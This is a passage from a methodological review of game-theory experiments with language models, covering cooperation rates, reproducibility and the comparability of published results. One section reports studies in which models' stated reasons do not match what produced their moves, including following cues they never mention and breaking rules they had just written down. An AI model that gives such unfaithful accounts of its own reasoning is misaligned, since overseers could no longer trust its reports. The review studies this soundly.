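Some of the differences might come from the opponents. The number of games credited to each of the sixteen models falls from 4,532 to 1,529 in steps of about 200, roughly what we would expect if each pairing counted towards only one of its two players. In that case, successive models didn't all face the same opponents. But the shifts are just as clear in just the rounds after the opponent had cooperated. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 67.2% of those rounds and GPT-5 mini in 10.5%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 12.5% and Gemini 3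 Flash in 83.6%. Different opponents are unlikely to explain gaps that large.

The effect of a new model generation is harder to separate from the effect of a changed setting. Affonso used the same prompts throughout, set the temperature to 1 and added no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), but he doesn't report which dated snapshots or what reasoning effort he used. GPT-5 mini and nano are reasoning models, unlike their predecessors, so the fall in cooperation coincided with a change in how the models arrive at an answer.

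His other results give some reason to doubt that reasoning explains the fall. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time in its ordinary mode and 39.3% in its reasoning mode. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5% and 26.5%. But these are other companies' models, and in ordinary mode they could also write out an explanation before choosing. Running GPT-5 mini at several levels of reasoning effort would be a better test, but OpenAI's schedule leaves little time for it.

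Studies that rerun a published game experiment on a later version of the same model are hard to find. The nearest substitute is to give two generations the same prompts, as Pal and colleagues did with GPT-4o and the full-size GPT-5. Both cooperated in all 50 of their first-round choices. In ten-round games with a known end, GPT-4o cooperated throughout and GPT-5 defected only in the last round. These results make it doubtful that the GPT-5 generation as a whole stopped cooperating. The near-total defection in Affonso's study may be due to the smaller models, his prompts or both.

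### What a researcher can preserve

Using a dated snapshot costs nothing and rules out an unannounced change of version. Keeping every prompt and setting in one's own files is also worthwhile. OpenAI plans to end its storage service for reusable prompts on 30 November 2026, so a researcher who kept the only copy there could lose the prompts before losing access to the model. After shutting down a model, OpenAI may in some cases sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using it, but few academic researchers could count on that.

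Transcripts last longer than models, and others can use them to recheck the analysis. Pechon-Elkins and Chun could correct their results because they had saved the raw replies. Affonso has published a script that regenerates all his figures from the stored data, without access to a model. The script is a good way to check the calculations, but it doesn't repeat the experiment. If a prompt was misleading, the regenerated figures will show exactly the same effect.

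The dispute over prime numbers shows how published records and access to the models serve different purposes. Chen and colleagues had released their questions and the models' replies, so Narayanan and Kapoor could see that all the numbers were prime. They had to run new tests to find out how the models handled composite numbers, which was possible only because both snapshots were still available.

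If a model's open weights are archived, researchers can ask it new questions for as long as someone has a computer that can run it. They can also fix the numerical precision and the software, and use programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though these programs are usually slower.

The drawback of relying on open-weight models is that the models people most want to know about often aren't among them. In Affonso's data, the open-weight models DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Ministral 14B cooperated between 20% and 38% of the time. The four larger Claude models cooperated about 70% of the time, though against a different set of opponents. An archive of open-weight models would therefore have preserved models that behave quite differently from Claude.

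For commercial models, the best available substitute is to rerun a small set of reference games at intervals, with fixed prompts and settings. If a model's rate varies by 20 points between runs, detecting a change of 10 points takes about 63 runs each time. Affonso paid roughly 15 cents per game for Claude Opus 4.6, and at that price each check of one prompt would cost about $10. Twelve independent monthly checks at the 0.05 level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm, though, so a surprising result needs a second check before anyone calls it drift.

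Each check should include an archived open model running on unchanged software. If its cooperation rate also shifts, the harness or the analysis is probably at fault. When a provider announces that it will retire a model, researchers can run the old and new models side by side while both are available, as OpenAI advises its customers to do. This measures how much the replacement differs from the old model on those prompts, which will be impossible after the shutdown.

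To reduce the risk of contamination, a researcher could publish half of the prompts and keep the rest private until the series ends.

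## Do a model's stated reasons explain its moves?

A model can easily write a plausible reason for a move whatever actually led to it, yet many papers quote these explanations as evidence of the model's motives. For example, a model that cooperates and writes that it wants to build trust may have cooperated for some other reason. An explanation that justifies a choice without describing what produced it is called a post-hoc rationalisation.

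The difference matters because researchers use motives to predict what a model will do when the payoffs, the opponent or the horizon change, whereas a cooperation rate describes only one experiment.

### Before or after the move

Each token in a model's reply can depend only on the text before it, so a reason written after the move can't have influenced that move. The reason may still correctly describe the internal computation that produced the move, but the text alone can't show whether it does.

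The naming-game prompt that Barrie and Törnberg reproduce tells the model to think step by step before deciding, but then asks for an answer with two fields, "value" and "reason", in that order. Unless the model reasons before filling in these fields, it picks a name first and writes the reason afterwards. The history in later prompts contains only moves and payoffs, so a reason written after the choice doesn't affect the rest of the game either.

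In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to write up to 500 words of reasoning and then the action on a new line. (This is a different team from the one behind HumanStudy-Bench.) Reasoning written before the move can influence it, but it doesn't have to. A model may lean strongly towards one action from the start and write an argument that leads there.

Some providers of reasoning-trained models return the model's intermediate text separately from its answer. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested DeepSeek-Reasoner, which returns its reasoning in a separate field. If a researcher quotes only the answer from such a model, the quoted reason may be a summary that the model wrote after it had decided.

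### Two tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the choice. Researchers can test this by inserting a cue that changes the model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. According to Wang, Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that models could follow a misleading cue without mentioning it.

Researchers could run the same test in a game by changing the order of the actions. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell from 85% to about 27%. So at least two thirds of its cooperative choices with the original order (58 of every 85) depended on that order, either directly or through what the other copy had done. If the model explained those choices only by its wish to build trust, it would leave out a cause. Bin Tareaf's software recorded optional reasons, but he didn't use them as data. If the released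 transcripts include them, someone could check whether Qwen3-14B ever mentions the order. The first round would be the best place to look, because no earlier moves could also explain the choice.

Researchers can also test whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer by changing the reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, paraphrased it and inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the text, the text probably didn't produce it. A changed answer shows that the text matters, though it may still leave out other causes.

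Neither version of the second test works when the model gives its reason after the move. A researcher could instead replace the recorded move with the opposite one and have the model write the reason again. If the model defends a move it never chose as fluently as the one it did, its explanations are weak evidence of how it chooses.

### Do stated plans match the moves?

Wang compared models' words and actions in Texas Hold'em poker, and separated two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the model does what it says it has decided to do, and whether that decision follows from its reasoning.

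The models' actions nearly always matched their stated decisions. When the models had to write their decision on a labelled line, the action contradicted that line in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But when Wang used a program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent mismatch was 26.4% for Claude and 22.0% for Gemini. The program treated the last such phrase as the model's decision, but models often mention actions they don't choose. Extracting plans from free text in this way can therefore produce an apparent gap between stated plans and actions that is mostly parsing error.

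The low mismatch rates don't show that the reasoning produced the moves, though. The labelled line comes just before the action, so the model only has to give the same decision twice, which a model that rationalises would also do.

To test whether Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions followed from its reasoning, Wang had the model write down its estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot it would have to pay to stay in, the rule it was using, and its decision. In one hand, it put its chance of winning at 42% and the share at 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if its chance of winning exceeded the share by more than 5 percentage points, so it should have raised. Instead, it only matched the bet, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

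Wang could fully interpret 653 decisions that disagreed with a reference strategy. In 218 of them, Claude broke the rule it had just written down, even though it had estimated its chances reasonably well. In all but one of the 218, its move was more cautious than the rule called for. Such cases made up only 8% of the DeepSeek-Reasoner errors that Wang could interpret, so explanations may be more reliable in one model than in another.

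Wang suggests that hedging language such as "marginal strength" overrides the rule. With an added instruction to apply the rule mechanically and without caveats, Claude broke it in 6.8% of decisions, down from 13.9%. But the instruction also required Claude to raise even with a weak-looking hand, so the same drop could occur if Claude had a habit of not raising and the hedging was a rationalisation.

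A model's stated reason can also contradict its move in a social dilemma. In the trust game that Liu and colleagues used, Gemma 3 12B wrote that action A0 guaranteed 10 points, while A1 could bring 20 or 4. It then chose A1 "to maximize potential gain while mitigating risk", although A0 was the risk-free option by its own description. Its description of the rules was also wrong, since A0 yields only 2 points if the other player defects.

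### Does the forecast lead to the move?

When the opponent is a program, a model's forecast of its opponent is easier to check than its motive, because the researcher knows the program's strategy. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each against five programs. The researchers split the model's reasoning for each move into sentences. After each sentence, they asked which strategy the opponent was following and which action the model would take, and read the answers from the token probabilities.

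In one round against a program that always cooperates, the model repeated the rules, then went over the history several times. Once it had confidently identified the opponent as always cooperating, its probability of defecting jumped within about five sentences. Across all 250 games, the model's forecast tended to change before its intended action did, whichever program it faced. This is much better evidence that reasoning is informative than a quotation would be. Earlier work, including by Lanham and colleagues, had suggested that a model settles on its answer early and that the remaining text has little effect.

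The paper reports that the action typically settled only 98% of the way through the reasoning, which may exaggerate how late the decision came. In the example above, defection became the more likely move soon after the midpoint and remained so, so the 98% figure probably reflects small late shifts in probability. The order of events also doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the move. The researchers tested causation more directly by removing sentences one at a time, but they measured the effect on the text that followed instead of on the final move.

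The model didn't always need a correct forecast to choose the best move. Against a program that chose at random, it identified the strategy only 26% of the time but chose the best action with an average probability of 87%. Defection is the best reply to both a random player and a constant defector, so the model could be wrong about its opponent and still make the right move. When the same move suits most opponents, agreement between forecast and move is therefore weak evidence that the forecast explains the move.

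The forecast mattered more against tit for tat, where a model that mistakes its opponent for a constant defector will retaliate when it should cooperate. Nearly half of these rounds ended with a wrong forecast, and in 94.6% of those the model had earlier made the right forecast and then abandoned it. A researcher who quoted an early sentence from such a round would credit the model with a belief it no longer held when it moved.

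The written reasoning also seems to have been incomplete. Using the tool that translates internal activity into words, the researchers found signs of ideas the model hadn't written down, such as fear of exploitation, though their detailed example covers a single round.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models often had accurate internal beliefs about a game but were poor at turning them into good actions, partly because the letters labelling the actions influenced their choices. For GPT-5.4 mini, this gap largely closed in games with two actions but reopened with three. Stating the beliefs in the prompt didn't consistently raise the models' payoffs. A correct forecast may therefore not determine a model's move, even when the forecast is in its prompt.

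### Counting motives in *The Memory Curse*

Liu and colleagues used stated reasons on a far larger scale. They had seven open-weight models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. They attribute the decline to a loss of forward-looking intent.

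The first evidence that a model's stated reasons are related to its moves comes from Liu and colleagues, who counted words about the long term and words about past events and risk in 378,000 reasoning texts. With 80 rounds visible, the share of long-term words averaged 0.504 in the combinations that kept cooperating and 0.340 in those that didn't.

We would expect a similar difference even if the words had no influence on the moves. A model shown 80 rounds of defection is likely to mention defection, and a model that is about to cooperate will tend to write the case for cooperating. The prompt also mentions the "long run" and a "long-term objective", so some of the forward-looking words may be repeated from the prompt. Mentioning defection also does not reliably predict it. Some models, including Llama 3.3 70B, mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their texts and still cooperated at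 high rates.

A stronger test would predict each move from the words in the reasoning, after accounting for the history the model saw. If two copies face the same history and the one that writes more about the future cooperates more often, the words add information beyond the history. The researchers should fix the word lists in advance and test them on new games.

Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B further on reasoning texts from the public goods game, selected for forward-looking language. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and by 15 to 79 percentage points in the other three games. But 98% of the selected texts ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

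They acknowledge this problem, but argue that the model is unlikely to have just memorised an action label, because the training also worked in games with different labels. This argument is weaker than it looks. According to the paper's appendix, the cooperative action was A0 in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, the same label as in the training texts. (The main text instead refers to "Option A/B" in the prisoner's dilemma.)

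The traveler's dilemma is a better test. In this game, two players each claim an amount, and the player with the lower claim gets a bonus. The cooperative claim was A3 and the least cooperative was A0, so copying the label A0 can't explain why Mistral's cooperation rate rose from 16.6% to 95.9%. But the model could have learned a general rule to choose the cooperative option. To rule that out, the researchers could train another copy on texts that end in cooperation but contain little forward-looking language.

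In their most convincing experiment, which doesn't rely on stated reasons, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds of the trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The number of visible rounds stayed the same, so the change in the history's content caused the recovery.

### Looking inside the model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined a model's internal activity to study what produces a cooperative choice. A language model processes its prompt through a series of layers, and a technique called the logit lens estimates how likely each answer is after each layer. In Llama 3 8B, defection was the more likely answer through the first 24 of 32 layers. The probability of cooperation then rose sharply to 95% before the last layer reduced it to 39%.

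They also found a direction in the model's internal activity that controls this choice. They moved the probability of cooperation from 0% to about 93%, without changing the prompt, by fixing the activity along that direction at different values in one layer. This is much stronger evidence about causes than any explanation the model could write. However, when they extracted the direction again from new prompts, they got a different one with almost no effect on cooperation, so the extraction does not reliably find a direction that controls the choice.

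The late surge towards cooperation disappeared when the actions were no longer called "Cooperate" and "Defect". A model's explanation might give trust or mutual benefit as the reason even if its choice depends on these words. We don't know what explanation Llama 3 8B would generate, because Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured probabilities and didn't analyse explanations. Prompting the model for its reasons while controlling its choice would be a good way to test whether its explanations are faithful.

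One of the paper's claims about reasoning seems to rest on a mistake. The paper reports that the final probabilities have the same ranking as the models' cooperation after step-by-step reasoning, and it describes Llama 3 70B as fully cooperative in that condition. But the model scored 0.00 there, which means mutual defection on the paper's scale (full cooperation scores 2). Before writing any reasoning, Llama 3 70B leaned towards cooperation more than the other two models, at 82%, but after reasoning it cooperated least. The two measurements used different histories and formatting, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model's initial leaning can be a poor guide to what it does after reasoning.

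Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also disclose a confound. Their prisoner's dilemma prompt stated the Nash equilibrium, telling the models that both players defect. They concluded that removing this hint made no difference, but they tested this only when the models answered with an action alone. A model that reasons step by step can copy the hint into its reasoning and act on it. If Llama 3 70B wrote that defection is the equilibrium, it might have been repeating the prompt, and the hint could also explain why it switched to defecting. The next step is to repeat the step-by-step condition without the hint.

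### Asking for reasons changes the moves

A request for reasoning can change the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, Qwen3-8B always cooperated by default, but an instruction to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points. An explanation written under that instruction is about the defections, so researchers can't use it to learn why the model cooperated without the instruction.

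The wording of the prompt also matters. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared three versions. The first asked for an action alone, the second told the model to think step by step, and the third said it could reason privately, without its opponent seeing. The table converts their scores into approximate cooperation rates, assuming that both players cooperated equally often.

| Model | Action only | Step by step | Private reasoning allowed |
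| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 15% | 67% |

The rates with private reasoning varied widely between runs for the three larger models, so their exact values are uncertain. The private version may have led to more cooperation because it promised secrecy, or because it made reasoning optional and some replies contained little of it.

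Reasoning can reduce a model's cooperation in one game and increase it in another. In *The Memory Curse*, with 80 rounds of history, Gemma 3 12B cooperated in the traveler's dilemma 100% of the time without reasoning and 35.3% of the time with it. In the public goods game, its payoffs show that it contributed nothing without reasoning, but it contributed 53.0% of the time with reasoning.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the harm from a long memory. Their strongest example is Llama 3.3 70B in the trust game, which cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. But for each model they highlight only the game that gave the most extreme result. In the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning lowered Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation from 100% to 36% of rounds when it could see no history. When it could see 80 rounds, it cooperated fully with or without reasoning.

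A researcher can avoid influencing a move by recording it first and asking for the reason in a separate request. The original prompt shouldn't mention the later question, and in a repeated game the explanation should stay out of the history. Asking for reasons then doesn't change the cooperation rate, but the model writes every explanation after choosing its move. To get reasoning that could have influenced the move, the researcher has to ask for it before the model chooses, preferably alongside a version of the experiment without it.

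### When explanations are useful

Reasoning is most likely to be informative when the model needs it to find a good move. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, the model's guess about its opponent was almost always inadequate before it began to reason, and reasoning generally improved it, so the written reasoning seems to have contributed to the final guess. A single choice between cooperating and defecting requires much less reasoning, and a model can easily produce a good argument for either action. A worked calculation in an unfamiliar game is therefore a more credible explanation of a move than a sentence about building trust in the prisoner's dilemma.

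Even when reasoning changes a model's moves, the content of the reasoning may not be the cause, since the instruction to reason could have the same effect by itself. To check this, a researcher could take the reasoning from a run that ended in defection, remove the final decision, and insert the rest into a run where the model would otherwise have cooperated. If the model then defects, the content probably matters.

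Explanations can also reveal problems with an experiment. Gemma's claim that A0 guaranteed 10 points shows that it had misread the rules, whether or not the mistake caused its move. An audit of the transcripts led Bin Tareaf to shuffle the names in his naming game. He based his conclusion on that test rather than on what the models had written about themselves.

Researchers can also report a model's explanations as behaviour. For example, "The model mentioned trust in 80% of its replies" is a valid finding about what the model writes. But these explanations are self-reports, like answers to a recognition probe, so they don't establish what the model based its choices on.

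Researchers who attribute a motive to a model should test what that motive predicts. If a model cooperates only to build trust, it should have no reason to cooperate in a round it knows is the last. In Pal and colleagues' games, GPT-5 defected in the last round, which fits this motive. GPT-4o cooperated even in the last round, so building trust for later rounds can't explain that choice, whatever reason the model might give.

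## Why can two published cooperation rates seldom be compared?

In Akata and colleagues' ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a copy of itself, but only in the first round with a program that defected once and then always cooperated. Its cooperation rate was therefore 100% with the first opponent and 10% with the second. The rate averaged 40% over the three simple programs GPT-4 faced, 70% over the five language models (including itself) and 59% over all eight opponents.

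All of these games used the same model, prompt and payoffs. Two separate studies usually differ in several of these, so a gap between their cooperation rates could come from the models or from any difference in the games.

### Six studies side by side

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) ran a tournament modelled on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1980 tournament. Language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 programs with fixed strategies. The table compares this game with those in four other studies.

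| Study | Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Rounds, and what the players knew | Instructed goal | Visible history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akata and colleagues | 10, 8, 5, 0 | 10, announced | None in the basic prompt | All earlier rounds |
| Fontana and colleagues | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 100, announced | Most points in the long run | Last 10 rounds |
| Singh and colleagues | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 50, known, or a 5% chance of ending after each round | None in the part of the prompt they print | All earlier rounds |
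| Liu and colleagues (*The Memory Curse*) | 300, 200, 100 and a lower S | Up to 500, with a stated 99% chance of another round | Highest total payoff in the long run | 0 to 80 rounds |
| Pal and colleagues, main experiment | 5, 3, 1, 0 | "Several rounds" | None, but the reward is the total number of points | Last round |

No two studies in the table have the same setup, even among the three with the same payoffs. The number of earlier rounds a model can see, listed in the last column, can by itself determine the result. In the prisoner's dilemma of Liu and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 2.7% of the time when it could see no earlier rounds and 100% of the time when it could see one.

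The studies also differ in how they turned play into a number. The next table adds Bin Tareaf's audit of small open-weight models.

| Study | Models | Opponent | Temperature | Repetitions | What the rate counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akata and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2, two older OpenAI models | Each other, copies, three programs | 0 | Apparently one game per pairing | One player's defections in each pairing |
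| Fontana and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 | Programs that choose at random | 0.7 | 100 games per setting | Cooperation at each level of hostility |
| Singh and colleagues | Not named in the text | 240 programs, other models, ten people | Not stated in the text | 20 per pairing | Cooperative moves, in one table only those after the opponent changed strategy |
| Liu and colleagues | Seven open-weight models | Copies | 0.7 | 3 runs | All choices in a run |
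| Pal and colleagues, main experiment | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B | None (the prompt describes the last round) | Settings with little randomness | 50 answers per situation | Cooperation after each possible outcome |
| Bin Tareaf | Twelve open-weight models | A copy | 0.7 | 30 runs | All choices in a run |

Fontana and colleagues also tested two of their models at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. Across levels of opponent hostility, the cooperation rates at different temperatures were correlated at 0.97 or higher. But a high correlation only means that the rates rise and fall together. GPT-3.5's cooperation rose steadily with the opponent's at high temperature and more abruptly at low temperature, so its rate against the same opponent could still differ between temperatures.

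Studies also differ in how they handle unreadable replies. Akata and colleagues avoided them by taking whichever of the two allowed tokens the model gave the higher probability. Neither Fontana and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues state what their software did with a reply it couldn't read, so a reader can't rule out that some of the recorded moves were defaults filled in by the parser.

### A random opponent never repays cooperation

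In Fontana and colleagues' games, each opponent cooperates with a fixed probability α, whatever the model does. Defecting earns the model 2 more points than cooperating if the opponent cooperates (5 instead of 3) and 1 more if the opponent defects (1 instead of 0), an average gain of 1 + α points a round. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, always cooperating yields an expected 150 points over 100 rounds, and always defecting yields 300.

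The prompt tells the model to get as many points as possible, so cooperating in these games works against that goal. However, the model isn't told that its opponent chooses at random. It is sensible to cooperate for a few rounds to find out whether the opponent responds, but still cooperating after 50 rounds is harder to justify.

In self-play, cooperating can raise a model's score because its copy may cooperate in return. But if neither copy ever defects, the researcher doesn't find out how the model would react to a defection.

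Pal and colleagues measured how often each model cooperates after every possible outcome of the last round, which makes it possible to calculate how much this matters. Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated after mutual cooperation. It cooperated 26% of the time after it had cooperated and the other player had defected, 98% after it had defected and the other player had cooperated, and 56% after mutual defection.

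Suppose Llama's opponent cooperates at random half the time. If Llama cooperated in the last round, it will cooperate in the next with probability (1 + 0.26)/2 = 0.63. If it defected, it will cooperate with probability (0.98 + 0.56)/2 = 0.77. Its long-run cooperation rate c then satisfies c = 0.63c + 0.77(1 − c), which gives about 68%. The table shows the same calculation for four of the models in a long game of about 100 rounds.

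| Model | With a copy | With an opponent that cooperates half the time | With a constant defector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 68% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 31% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2% | 1% |

All four models look almost equally cooperative in self-play, but the cooperation rates of Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o differ by 66 percentage points against the random opponent. These rates are predicted rather than observed, on the assumption that a model with a longer history would still react to the last round in the same way.

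### Is Llama cooperative or exploitative?

Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B was exploitative, cooperating less than 30% of the time against every random opponent that sometimes defected. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see the last ten rounds.

Both experiments used a temperature of 0.7, told the model to maximise its points in the long run, and showed it ten rounds of history. Given their payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation in either experiment only if the continuation probability is at least 0.5. The table lists the main differences between them.

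| | Fontana and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Could it explain the gap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Probably not alone. Llama 3 70B always cooperated in self-play in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's named game |
| Horizon | 100 rounds, known | 99% chance of another round | Probably not. Llama 3.3 cooperated even in a known last round in Pal and colleagues' games |
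| Reasoning before the move | No | Yes | No. Llama 3.3 also cooperated fully without reasoning |
| Action names | Cooperate, Defect | A0, A1 | Unlikely, since the word "cooperate" tends to raise cooperation |
| Opponent | A random program | A copy | Yes |

The opponent is the best candidate because a single strategy can produce both results. Fontana and colleagues compared Llama 3's moves with several well-known strategies and found that grim trigger fitted best at every level of hostility. Against a random opponent, a grim-trigger player cooperates for an average of about 1/(1 − α) rounds before it starts to defect. That is 2 of 100 rounds if the opponent cooperates half the time and 10 of 100 if it cooperates 90% of the time. In self-play, neither copy defects first, so the cooperation rate is 100%. (Llama 3 saw only ten rounds, so it could lose sight of an old defection and cooperate again,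 which would raise its rates against the random programs.)

Pal and colleagues' experiments give some support to this explanation. When their prompt stated a probability that the game would end, as the prompt in *The Memory Curse* did, Llama 3.3 played grim trigger. A direct test would keep the prompt from *The Memory Curse* but have Llama 3.3 play against a random program instead of a copy of itself. If its cooperation rate then fell below 30%, the apparent conflict between the two studies would mostly disappear.

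### When does the game end?

Singh and colleagues used two horizons. Some games lasted a known 50 rounds, where backward induction leads to constant defection. Others had a 5% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of 20 rounds and makes cooperation a possible equilibrium. The researchers don't say which horizon their reported cooperation rates come from.

The horizon described to players can also differ from the one the software uses. Liu and colleagues told players that there was a 99% chance of another round and described this as the actual rule, with a maximum of 500 rounds. Under that rule, an average game would last about 99 rounds, and fewer than 1% of games would reach the maximum. But the paper reports 378,000 reasoning texts, which is the product of seven models, four games, nine history lengths, three runs and 500 rounds. This suggests that every run lasted the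 full 500 rounds.

A longer game gives more weight to late rounds, when cooperation may already have broken down. With 80 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-20B earned an average of 113.8 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection pays 100 and mutual cooperation pays 200. Weighting each round by the chance that a game would reach it raised the average to 134.5. Both averages are imprecise because they come from only three runs, but the weighted average was higher at every history length. The model would probably have looked more cooperative if the games had ended at random.

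Models also differ in how much they respond to the horizon. In Pal and colleagues' main series, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the same strategy whether the stated chance of the game ending was 1% or 50%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the chance rose. A difference in horizon could therefore explain why two studies of GPT-5 report different cooperation rates, but not why two studies of Claude Sonnet 4 do.

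### One sentence about the goal

In the same experiments, Pal and colleagues' basic prompt already told each model that its reward would be the total number of points it accumulated. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" gave the models almost no new information about the game, but Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost all the time. Llama 3.3 played grim trigger, and GPT-5 kept a strategy that allowed cooperation.

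Other sentences in the prompt changed the models' choices more. When instructed to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five models always defected, except that GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 sometimes cooperated in the first round. When instructed to be a saint, four of the five always cooperated.

The results from the newer models make it unsafe to compare a study that states a goal with one that doesn't. The instructed goal doesn't always have a large effect, though. When Akata and colleagues added explicit goals to their prompt, GPT-4 was still reluctant to forgive a defection.

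Even players with similar goals can have reason to play differently. Liu and colleagues told players to think about the long run and added that their current action might influence the other player's future decisions. Together these are an argument for cooperating, and a good one in self-play. In Fontana and colleagues' games, a player with the same concern for the long run has no reason to cooperate once it realises that its opponent chooses at random.

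### Payoffs with misleading labels

Affonso's study of 38 games includes four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, which he calls canonical, medium, harsh and mild. At least three properties of the payoffs affect how easy it is to cooperate.

In the 1960s the psychologist Anatol Rapoport proposed the index (R − P)/(T − S), which divides each player's gain from mutual cooperation by the full range of payoffs. Cooperation should be more likely when the index is higher. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least (T − R)/(T − P), so here a lower value makes cooperation easier to sustain.

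The third property is how much a player has to trust its opponent. Suppose a game continues with probability 0.9 after each round, and a player must choose between grim trigger and constant defection without knowing which its opponent has chosen. With the canonical payoffs, if the opponent plays grim trigger, grim trigger scores an expected 30 points and constant defection scores 5 + 9 = 14, a difference of 16. If the opponent always defects, grim trigger scores 1 point less than constant defection because it cooperates in the first round. Grim trigger therefore has the higher expected score if the chance that the opponent plays it is more than 1/17, or about 6%.

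| Version | T, R, P, S | Rapoport's index | Continuation probability needed | Trust needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canonical | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 6% |
| Medium | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 6% |
| Harsh | 7, 3, 1, 0 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 7% |
| Mild | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Akata and colleagues | 10, 8, 5, 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 17% |

The mild version is no easier than the canonical one by any of these measures. It has the lowest index of the five games and requires the most trust, because mutual cooperation earns only 1 point more than mutual defection, while cooperating with a defector loses 2 points. The label "mild" does fit the temptation to defect, which is 1 point instead of 2. A reader who sees only the labels "mild" and "harsh" could easily misjudge which result is more surprising.

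In the harsh version, two players who take turns exploiting each other also earn (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 points each a round, more than the 3 they would earn by always cooperating. The best joint result therefore has a cooperation rate of 50%. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that T + S be less than 2R, a standard condition for the repeated game. Affonso's harsh version violates this condition, as does his medium version, where T + S equals 2R.

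Researchers can't use these measures to convert a cooperation rate from one set of payoffs to another, because models respond differently to payoffs. Pal and colleagues raised the cost of cooperating in steps, which raised the continuation probability needed to sustain cooperation from 0.1 to 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same strategy at every step, while GPT-5 cooperated less and came close to constant defection when the cost was very high.

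### What reviews and methods sections reveal

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed social simulations in which language models act as the members of a society. It found that validation was weak and that many studies relied only on a subjective judgement that the behaviour was believable. *The PIMMUR Principles* audited such simulations, including game experiments, for design flaws.

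Fontana and colleagues reviewed earlier game experiments and found that each had at least one of four weaknesses. Some didn't check whether the model understood the prompt, some ran only a few rounds, some gave the model a persona, and some counted cooperative choices without looking at how play developed. They blame the combination of these weaknesses for sometimes contradictory findings. They don't count how many studies had each weakness, and they designed their own experiment to avoid all four, so their review isn't neutral. But the two tables above support their complaint about comparability.

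Missing details also make errors hard to find. Singh and colleagues report that their model cooperated in 81.4% of its moves against fixed-strategy opponents and earned an average payoff of 4.25. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player earns at most 3 points when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, so the highest possible average is 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37 points a round. Even if the 81.4% includes the opponent's moves, the maximum is 3.74. The reported payoff may be on a different scale or cover different rounds, but the paper doesn't define it, so readers can't tell whether the figure is wrong.

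The same paper also contradicts itself on how well language models adapt when an opponent changes strategy, which is one of its main questions. According to the abstract, they rival or surpass people, but according to the list of contributions, they are worse. The results table supports the abstract, with the model adapting in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, though only ten people took part. A conference checklist at the end refers to a limitations section that the paper doesn't have, and the entry on data and code still reads "TODO".

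### Striking results

Researchers and journals may be more likely to publish a paper reporting that a model is surprisingly kind or ruthless than one reporting that its behaviour depends on the prompt. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly this selection affects game experiments with language models, but its possible size is easy to estimate.

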